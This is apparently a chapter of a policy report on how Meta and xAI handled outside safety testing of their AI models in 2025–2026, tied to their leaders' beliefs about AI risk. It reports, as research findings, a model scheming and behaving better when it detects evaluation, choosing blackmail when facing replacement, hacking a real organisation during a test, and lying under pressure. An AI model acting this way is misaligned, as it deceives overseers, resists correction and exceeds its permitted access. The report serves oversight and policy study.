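Meta offers a rare chance to compare one company's outside testing under different AI leaders. In June 2025 it hired Alexandr Wang to run its AI work, and at the end of that year Yann LeCun, its most famous sceptic about AI risk, left. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which Apollo Research had tested for scheming. But the change in AI leadership may not explain that testing, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, although it had released those of its earlier Llama models, and a new Californian law had taken effect three months before the launch.

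### Why LeCun dismissed the danger

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In May 2024 he wrote on X that the field needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling AI much smarter than people. That October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S."

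LeCun's reasons were technical. He argued in talks from 2023 that a language model's errors must pile up because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of permanently taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. By this argument, such a system couldn't carry out a long plan, so it couldn't carry out a takeover either.

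The weak point is the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models now often notice and fix their errors. If errors piled up in this way, it would be hard to explain even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, about 11 hours, or GPT-6 Astra's elaborate attacks in UK AISI's simulations.

LeCun also argued that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation of what an action would lead to. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he described a system with one. It would predict the results of several possible sequences of actions and choose the sequence with the lowest total penalty. Designers would fix some of the penalties in advance, so that the system couldn't learn to ignore them. Making the system safe would then mean adding the right penalties, or guardrails, and improving them over time, much as engineers made jet engines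 reliable.

LeCun didn't expect such a system to want power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and doesn't come with intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine needs no such drive to be dangerous. A robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun thought designers would easily add objectives to prevent this. LeCun and Russell therefore disagree largely about whether people can write good enough guardrails before a system is powerful enough to exploit the gaps.

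This view makes a test for catastrophic risk look like a waste of money, because the model is almost certainly not dangerous. But LeCun also argued that nobody can reliably control what today's language models write. He thought them harmless because they were weak. Someone who accepted his view on control but thought the models were becoming capable would have a strong reason to test them.

LeCun also had political objections. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated spying campaign, and a US senator called for regulation. LeCun told the senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He believed AI companies were exaggerating the danger so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

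### What LeCun controlled

LeCun joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory, FAIR. In 2018 he became chief AI scientist and stopped running the lab day to day. FAIR researchers built the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, but a separate product group under Ahmad Al-Dahle developed Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun has described his part in Llama as indirect, apart from pushing Meta to release Llama 2 openly.

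After Meta reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025, Yann LeCun reported to Alexandr Wang. On 19 November, LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company building AI with world models.

LeCun therefore probably influenced whether Meta published its weights, but he isn't known to have approved or refused a safety test. He may still have influenced the people who did, since executives can pick up their colleagues' views, as Hudson found for politics, and LeCun was Meta's most eminent scientist. But such indirect influence is much weaker than the belief account requires, so his departure alone explains little.

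### Zuckerberg and Wang

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't outvote him. In a live video in July 2017, he said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI, and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people can examine them. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

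On the scale used for other leaders, he moved from dismissive to mixed. The change came before Muse Spark, as the belief account predicts. But it also came a few months after the disappointing launch of Llama 4, when Meta was spending heavily to catch up and had less to gain from giving its best work away.

Wang co-founded Scale AI, which sells training data and model testing to AI developers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025 and made Wang its chief AI officer. Three months earlier, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The paper treats advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. It warns that terrorists could use AI to make bioweapons and that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and it proposes that rival states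 deter one another from racing to superintelligence. It also recommends keeping the weights of the most capable models away from dangerous groups, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier practice of publishing its models' weights.

Wang counts as concerned, though he has often seemed more worried about China than about the technology. In January 2025 he bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Unlike LeCun, he had authority over releases. As chief AI officer, he was one of the two key decision-makers on risk thresholds for Muse Spark.

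### How outsiders tested Llama

Meta involved outsiders before releasing Llama models, but mostly in exercises it ran itself. More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, red-teamed *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two studies in which Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help an attacker more than the internet alone. In the hacking study, 62 Meta volunteers attempted attacks with and without the model. In the chemical and biological weapons study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional attack, and experts scored the plans. Neither study found significant extra help from the model. Outside specialists helped with the weapons study, but Meta designed both studies and published the results. No government body or named private evaluator is known to have tested a Llama model for catastrophic risks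 before its release.

In *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024), Politico reported that Meta was among the companies that had not given UK AISI the pre-release access the British government had requested. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops" in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

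The objection was reasonable, because a company that repeats similar tests for a dozen governments pays for every round and learns less from each one. But it would have been more convincing if Meta had then announced a testing agreement with the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements four months later, and as of June 2026 Meta still had not.

In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental chat version of Llama 4 to LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, and it ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public, so the ranking was of little use for judging the public model. LMArena measures popularity rather than danger, but a safety evaluator given the wrong version would have the same problem.

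### What changed with Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it also adopted a stricter safety policy that added loss of control to the risks it assesses. The policy introduced a safety report for Meta's most advanced models, whether open or closed. Meta promised in the announcement to disclose where its own evaluations had fallen short, but it didn't promise that outsiders would test every model.

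Apollo tested a version of Muse Spark saved near its launch. One set of tests looked for scheming. During a task, the model could find information showing that its assigned goal conflicted with what its developer wanted, and Apollo checked whether it would then pursue the goal covertly. Meta reports that the model did this at limited rates in realistic settings. It did so much more often when Apollo gave it strong incentives to pursue the goal and favourable conditions for scheming.

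Muse Spark also recognised many of the tests as tests, at the highest rate Apollo had seen. In its reasoning, which Apollo could evidently read, the model named organisations such as Apollo and decided to behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Meta followed this up by using another model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, then compared the answers with and without those signs. Meta's headline finding is that awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, but the 20 include evaluations where the model showed no awareness at all. Meta directly compared answers in ten evaluations and found a significant difference in three. In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test. For example, when asked about charts that were missing, it made up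 an answer 14% of the time if it suspected a test and 32% of the time if it didn't. Meta cautions that something else could have caused both the suspicion and the better answers. It found no sign of the problem in its tests for dangerous abilities.

Meta also found harmful behavior in its own tests. When Muse Spark faced replacement or a conflict over its goal in simulated office work, it took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta launched Muse Spark anyway, reasoning that Meta AI didn't yet let it act as an independent agent.

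Meta let an outsider look for the kind of misbehaviour that LeCun thought far-fetched, and it published an awkward result. This is more than it is known to have done for Llama, but less than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Meta judged that Muse Spark would be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, but it is unclear whether an independent evaluator checked this judgement before launch. Some users also had early versions before the main launch, after only preliminary risk assessments.

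In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular announced that it had started working with Meta and described its tests of Muse Spark's hacking ability. The tests included CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own set of long, multi-stage attacks. Meta lists a score of zero on that benchmark among its pre-deployment results, which suggests that the work took place before launch but doesn't show who ran the test.

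### The breach during an outside test

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and let outside developers build their own agents on it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model succeeded on 92.9% of attempts at Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, would be "high risk" for hacking.

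Harmful actions in the simulated office fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. The improvement could be real, or the new model could be better at recognising the test. Apollo's result for the first Muse Spark makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, and it is unclear whether Apollo tested version 1.1.

Meta did use outside red-teaming. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over the model. The success rate of a single attack fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. But some of the evidence Meta calls third-party is less independent than that label suggests. Its section on third-party red-teaming for harmful requests lists only one test, FORTRESS. Researchers at Scale AI, which Wang co-founded and Meta half owns, created the test in 2025. Muse Spark 1.1 scored better on FORTRESS than the three rival models Meta compared it with. The test may be good,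 but an auditor with the same ties to a client would have to disclose them.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during an outside evaluation by Irregular. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the incident in a letter that questioned Meta's safeguards. Irregular had given the model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to hack a practice target, but had failed to block internet access. The model found a security flaw in a real organisation's systems and used it. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) also reports unauthorised changes to those systems and similar recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

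Muse Spark 1.1 had seemed weak at hacking compared with its rivals, scoring 0.5% on CyScenarioBench while GPT-5.5 scored 26%. Evidently, a model can fail nearly all of a hard benchmark and still break into a real target that has an ordinary flaw.

The breach gives Meta good reason to be cautious about outside testers, because a tester it had chosen made the mistake that let the model out. But it is a poor argument for relying on Meta alone. In the letter, the senator also asked about Meta's own containment and monitoring, and about who had authorised reduced safeguards for the test.

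In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it calls its most capable models to date (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). They are meant for agents that do personal and professional tasks. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the protections Meta had added, but these are different from an outside check on whether they work. It is not established whether anyone outside Meta tested either model for catastrophic risks before release.

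| Release | Who led model development | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Al-Dahle | Contractors and vendors, in Meta's own exercise |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Al-Dahle | Specialists, in Meta's own study |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Al-Dahle | No independent catastrophic-risk test known |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Wang | Apollo; probably Irregular |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Wang | Gray Swan; timing of Irregular's test not established |
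| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Wang | Not established |

### Meta and CAISI

Meta was bringing in private evaluators but had not agreed to let the American government test its models. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, Meta became the only major American developer without an agreement. In June, the *New York Times* reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Kuo (2026) wrote in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* that Meta's policy team was in "tense negotiations" with the Commerce Department.

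Meta's public reply to the request for outside testing was "We hope to sign the agreement soon," which Hale (2026) used as a title. A company can support testing and still argue for weeks about terms, especially when the tester may want a version of the model without safeguards. But 15 days after Hale's article, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 when it couldn't rule out a high risk from hacking, the danger that most concerned Washington. If Meta hadn't signed by then, it launched the model without the check officials had been asking for.

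There is no known announcement that Meta signed, but the company stayed in touch with the White House about a separate set of voluntary hacking tests, which the administration finalised at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that Anthropic was invited to discuss them, and that OpenAI and Google reportedly were too. Meta's staff also reviewed the text at the White House that week. Reading the rules for a test doesn't commit a company to taking it, so it is not established whether Meta has ever given CAISI a model before release.

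In September Zuckerberg began to support outside checks, endorsing independent evaluators in a post on the 15th and citing legal liability. Liability is a reason to test even for a leader who dismisses catastrophic risks such as extinction. Meta's model had broken into another organisation only weeks before the post.

Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. The one-page accord set no penalties or deadlines. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company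 was to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the company's internal controls were working, and a committee of the company's board would review the findings.

In June Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement, and by the end of September its chief executive had drafted an industry pledge on outside auditors. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because under the pledge each company hires its own auditor, who could check the company's controls by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing an unreleased model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

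### What explains the change

The case that new leadership mattered is stronger than LeCun's limited authority suggests, because Wang brought people with him. Wang co-wrote *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024), a set of more than 3,000 questions that measures whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. His co-authors included Nathaniel Li, the lead author, and Summer Yue, who ran Scale's safety and evaluation lab. Yue is the contact for Meta's first Muse Spark report and Li for the second, and Meta used their benchmark on both models. This resembles the pattern Bertrand and Schoar looked for, in which managers bring their way of working from one company to the next.

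This explanation is wrong about the leader's role. Zuckerberg hired Wang when Meta was falling behind, and he probably wanted better models more than better safety tests. If so, Wang's team improved the testing as a side effect. That fits Fee and colleagues' warning that a company may decide to change course before it picks the new leader. The theory also can't explain the trouble with CAISI, since Wang was in charge of AI then too. Scale had agreed in early 2025 to evaluate models for CAISI's predecessor, so he was hardly hostile to government testing.

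Perhaps Meta changed because it stopped releasing its models' weights. When it published Llama, any researcher could examine the model, and Meta could argue that anyone was free to test it. Muse Spark's weights are not public, so Meta has to give outsiders access if it wants their scrutiny. Closing the model also gave Meta more control over government testing. CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST reports, and it could have downloaded a Llama model in the same way. This may be why the lack of an agreement caused so little trouble before 2026. To examine Muse Spark without its safeguards, CAISI needs Meta's permission.

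But scrutiny after release can't replace scrutiny before it, because a developer can't recall published weights. Meta therefore had more reason to bring in evaluators for Llama than for Muse Spark. OpenAI sought outside review before it published the gpt-oss weights. Meta could have asked Apollo to test Llama 4, and openness doesn't explain why it apparently didn't.

California's Senate Bill 53 probably explains much of Meta's new policy and report, including their new attention to loss of control. The law took effect in January 2026, and Muse Spark was the first major model Meta launched after that. The law requires a published safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control. Meta's documents match these requirements closely.

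The law doesn't explain why Meta used Apollo as an outside evaluator, because Meta could have complied by disclosing that it had used none. The law also didn't require Meta to put Apollo's finding in the abstract, where journalists were sure to see it. European law is an even weaker explanation, since Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

The remaining possibility is that Meta accepts testers it chooses and resists others. It put off UK AISI in 2024 and still had no agreement with CAISI in June 2026, but it went to Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan voluntarily. Zuckerberg's accord lets companies pick their auditors. This explanation fits more of the record than the others, and it is hard to reconcile with the incentive account, which predicts that companies will favour government testers. Meta favoured non-government testers, and Washington pressured it for months as a result.

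Even so, saying that Meta prefers friendly testers makes it sound more evasive than the evidence supports. Apollo was free to find something embarrassing, and it did. Meta may also have been close to an agreement with CAISI that it never announced. More importantly, that preference can't explain why Meta started using such testers in 2026, because it could have hired Apollo two years earlier. Wang's team and the Californian law better explain the timing, while Meta's wish to choose its own testers explains who got access.

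Meta's case therefore gives some support to the idea that leaders' beliefs explain which companies accept outside testing, but mainly for the beliefs of Wang and the staff around him. Zuckerberg's opinions shifted less and are harder to separate from Meta's commercial interests, and only he could overrule everyone else. If he has to choose between a launch date and a tester's warning, his decision will be much better evidence of what he believes than a post or an accord.

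## xAI and Elon Musk's warnings

xAI is the hardest case for the view that leaders' beliefs about risk explain which companies accept outside testing. Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, yet in July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without publishing a safety report. Meta, by contrast, started using outside testers under a founder who had long played down the danger.

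### What Musk has said about the danger

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Two months later he told an audience at MIT that building it was like "summoning the demon". In July 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster happened. He gave no probabilities in these warnings. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%. In September 2026 he welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

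Musk's 20% chance of danger referred to AI in general, built by anyone, at some point in the future. He could believe that estimate and still think the chance that the current Grok is dangerous is close to zero. If the 20% did apply to Grok, testing would easily be justified under the simple rule for when a test is worth its cost. A $25 million test with a 10% chance of catching a danger that insiders missed would be worth running if the harm exceeded $1.25 billion.

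Musk has also sounded resigned. At the Grok 4 launch, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. A leader who thinks he can't change the outcome has less reason to have his company's models tested, even if he thinks the danger is high.

### Why Musk expects a truth-seeking AI to be safe

In April 2023, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build a maximally truth-seeking AI that tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI was unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe. xAI launched that July with the mission of understanding the universe. Three years later, Musk still used similar language, describing a new model, Grok 4.5, as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

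Musk also thinks that training an AI to say things it has concluded are false makes it dangerous. His usual example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission.

The curiosity strand is weak because being interesting is poor protection. Biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. A curious AI might keep a few people to study, or build more telescopes with resources that people need. Developers also can't yet reliably give a model the goal they want. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects, which is not how a truth-seeker should behave. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that a later model, when asked what it would do without duties or constraints,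 expressed desires to explore the universe, but also to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. It may only have been echoing science fiction, but people who fear losing control of AI worry most about the last three ambitions.

Musk's argument that truth-seeking makes an AI safe applies only to a model that really has that goal. A leader who relies on this argument should therefore want a tester like Apollo, more than most leaders do, to check whether Grok is honest when it has a reason to lie. The argument could still make outside testing seem unnecessary, because if the right goal makes an AI safe, training matters most and a later inspection adds little. Many outside tests also measure how often a model refuses requests, and someone who thinks rival models are too censored might not care much about the score. This is a guess about Musk's reasoning, since he isn't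 known to have said that truth-seeking makes outside testing redundant.

xAI (2025) made a related point in its August 2025 risk framework, noting that Grok was open to "public interaction and scrutiny" on X, Musk's social network, where staff could watch for problems and respond quickly. The public had caught Grok praising Hitler the month before. But X users can't see what Grok tells someone who asks about pathogens in a private chat, and they only start looking for problems after launch. xAI conceded in the same document that private use limits what outsiders can report.

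### The dispute over Grok 4

When Grok 4 came out without a system card, safety researchers at two rival companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Marks admitted that OpenAI and Google had their own problems with late safety reports, but said they at least tested their models before launch and documented what they found.

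Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

Hendrycks was probably right that xAI had run some tests, since the company published results for Grok 4 six weeks after launch. But that doesn't answer most of the criticism, which was about documentation. All three men had ties to a company with an interest in the outcome. An outside evaluator with access before launch could easily have settled the dispute.

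Even the August card left questions about outside testing unanswered. In the first version, xAI wrote that UK AISI had tested the model. Within a day or two, xAI deleted the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that third-party tests had found Grok 4 worse at hacking than a human professional. Nobody has publicly explained the deletion. UK AISI may have objected to the wording, or to being named at all. It is also unclear whether the test took place before launch.

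### What xAI's policies promise about outsiders

xAI made its firmest promise first. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI said it "will" have both internal and "qualified external red teams" attack Grok's safeguards. The draft applied only to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, so it may not have covered Grok 4.

The promise was gone by August. In the final framework, xAI called third-party review an important method but committed to very little of it. xAI "may" publish certain information, such as benchmark results, and "as necessities dictate" it may show the unredacted versions to outside red teams or government agencies. That clause covers only documents, which an evaluator can read without having access to the model. More usefully, xAI said it might let trusted outside safety auditors get answers to dangerous requests that Grok would normally refuse.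 This would be close to the helpful-only access that OpenAI gives some of its testers.

In December 2025 xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's new law and kept the wording on outsiders. It added periodic audits, but assigned them to its own "risk owners", the staff responsible for the risks.

The version of xAI's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no section on third-party review. xAI (2026) still says that it works to identify the steps where a would-be attacker most needs help, but no longer says, as it did in the 2025 frameworks, that it does this with government bodies, private testing firms and academics. The new framework does mention red-teaming by human experts, without specifying whether they come from outside the company. It also mentions an outside audit of information security, which examines how well xAI guards its systems rather than what Grok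 can do.

This is odd, because the new framework takes much of its vocabulary from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which xAI has signed and which calls for independent evaluators. xAI could still be using them and reporting to the EU in private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made a milder version of this complaint, finding that five developers, including xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

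xAI's frameworks are an imperfect guide to its conduct. In August 2025 it set a rule that it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

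### What xAI has reported release by release

| Model | Outside safety testing that xAI reported | Safety tester named |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | A hacking test, reported after launch | UK AISI, until xAI removed the name |
| Grok 4.20 (card of April 2026) | Tests of refusals, deception and scheming | No |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | None in the card's sections on hacking, biology, chemistry or jailbreaks | No |
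| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | No section of the card devoted to it | Not established |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | Not established | Not established |

Grok 4.20 is the best entry in xAI's record. The company gave an early version of the model to outside evaluators, who tested which requests it refused, focusing on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception and scheming. This testing covered loss of control as well as misuse. Grok 4.20 therefore gets a "yes" by the same standard as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although the record for xAI as a whole is "not established". But the early version may have differed from the one xAI released. The company also didn't name the evaluators or report what they found, so readers can't check whether the testers were competent or the results were reassuring.

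Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July 2026. Forkast noted that it shipped without a model card or any independent evaluation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) appeared six days later, and its introduction gives its main purpose as describing what the model could do. The company reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests when attacked with jailbreaks. Two weeks after that, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that an attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply, while a Claude model and a GPT model held up. SpaceXAI's and FAR.AI's results for Grok could both be accurate, since a model can resist nearly every attack on a list and still fall to someone who keeps trying. FAR.AI ran its test after release, but the result suggests what an outside tester might have told the company beforehand.

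The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), names the dozen outside organisations that ran tests of coding, office work, law and engineering. The company evidently has no general objection to outside testing, which makes secrecy a less likely explanation for the absence of safety testers. Unlike a finding about bioweapons, these results also help to sell Grok.

SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the model's card documents evaluations of its safeguards, but it is not established whether outsiders carried out any of them. On its public safety page, *Trust & Safety*, xAI promises detailed model cards and contact with the wider safety community but doesn't mention outside testing.

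### SpaceX and CAISI

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and later went public. xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. Around the time of the Grok 4.5 launch, SpaceX also decided to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026).

SpaceX's takeover of xAI left Musk in charge, and his stated views on AI didn't noticeably change, but he now had more to lose. SpaceX earns a large part of its income from NASA and the Pentagon, so bad relations with Washington would cost far more than a few sales of Grok. xAI signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, three months after the takeover, as the incentive account would predict. However, Google and Microsoft signed on the same day, and neither had been taken over.

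It is unclear whether CAISI has tested any Grok model under that agreement, and CAISI keeps many of its evaluations private. Still, xAI's release that summer contrasts sharply with OpenAI's. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter co-written by xAI's safety adviser, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the limited preview that the government had requested. Grok 4.5 had come out a day earlier. Officials may have examined Grok 4.5 privately, or they may have thought it less dangerous.

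### Can the belief account explain xAI?

Someone who thinks leaders' beliefs determine which companies accept outside testing can reply in several ways. Replies that evidence could prove wrong are more valuable than those that only protect the view from evidence.

The simplest explanation is that Musk doesn't mean what he says. If he isn't really afraid, xAI's thin testing record is what the belief account predicts. But this is circular if the only evidence of insincerity is the lack of testing. There is also some evidence that he is sincere. His warnings began before he had an AI company to promote, and in February 2016 he wrote privately to colleagues at OpenAI that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Private messages like this one could be used to test the claim of insincerity, and so far they suggest that his fear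 was real.

A second reply is that xAI has too few safety staff to arrange outside tests. Preparing access and answering a tester's questions takes people. But Musk decides how large the safety team is, and the belief account began from the idea that a frightened leader hires safety staff and gives them power. A company short of safety staff also has more reason to use outside testers. Money can't be the obstacle for a group that can spend $60 billion on Cursor, about 2,400 times the cost of the illustrative $25 million test. If the reply is right, testing will grow as the safety team does, but that would mostly show that a leader's fear isn't enough to get a company to accept outside testing.

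A better reply is that the relevant belief is about testing rather than danger. Musk could be terrified of AI and still think outside testers are useless, like the leader in the last row of the table on when a test is worthwhile. But xAI would then be expected to refuse outside safety testers consistently, and it used some for Grok 4.20 and then signed with CAISI. Musk also supported SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Perhaps he distrusts particular testers, or distrusts them only some of the time, but without a statement from him saying so, the only evidence for that belief is the behaviour it is meant to explain.

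Musk may instead think Grok isn't dangerous yet. If so, outside testing should increase as the models become more capable. On a test of practical virology, where human experts average about 22%, Grok 4.20 scored 54% and Grok 4.5 scored 65.5%. By xAI's own figures, Grok 4.5 also beat GPT-5.5 at building working attacks on known software flaws. Yet xAI reported outside safety tests for Grok 4.20, but none for Grok 4.5 in the sections covering these dangers. Unless CAISI or somebody else tested Grok 4.5 without saying so, the prediction has failed.

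That leaves the reply that Musk thinks catching up matters more, which I find the most believable of the lot.

If Musk fears a careless rival, even a short delay for testing may look dangerous to him. This fits his 2016 email, in which he feared that a rival would win, and it fits the company's pace. Musk announced on 28 June that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and the model launched ten days later. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that he planned to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year.

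But a monthly schedule can still leave time for testing. Apollo spent three days on GPT-6 Astra, and an evaluator could have worked on Grok 4.5 during the ten days when SpaceX and Tesla engineers were trying it. Forkast also reported that Musk's company was renting computing power to Anthropic for roughly $1.25 billion a month. That seems inconsistent with thinking that everything depends on beating the other developers, though the money may help pay for Grok.

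The larger problem is that a leader who had no fear of AI and simply wanted to sell more of it would hurry in the same way. The two motives would lead to different behaviour only when the race eases. If fear of rivals keeps Musk from testing, xAI should bring in outside testers once it takes the lead, or once its competitors agree to slow down, as he said in September 2026 he would like them to. If xAI uses that extra time for another launch instead, this defence of the belief account fails too.

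## Where leaders stood on compulsory testing

A company that accepts outside testing binds only itself, while a law would also bind its rivals. Leaders may therefore want a law that requires more or less than their own companies do. Musk has taken both positions. In 2024, he backed a California bill that would have made large AI developers hire outside auditors. Two years later, he reportedly helped stop the creation of a national body that would have tested models before release. OpenAI opposed the bill and supported the national body.

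### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a threshold that few models, if any, had reached. The bill required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

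The developer would have run these tests itself and kept records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was obeying the law, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, and show the attorney general the full version on request. The bill therefore didn't require an outsider to examine an unreleased model. A first violation that caused serious harm, or threatened it imminently, could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, and later violations up to 30%.

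Musk wrote on X on 26 August 2024 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had long wanted governments to regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. xAI was then building a supercomputer in Memphis with about 100,000 chips, so he must have expected the bill to cover its future models. His safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, was also closely involved with the bill, which the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored.

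Five days before Musk's post, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Kwon argued that it would slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules about national security. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their offices were, and that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it.

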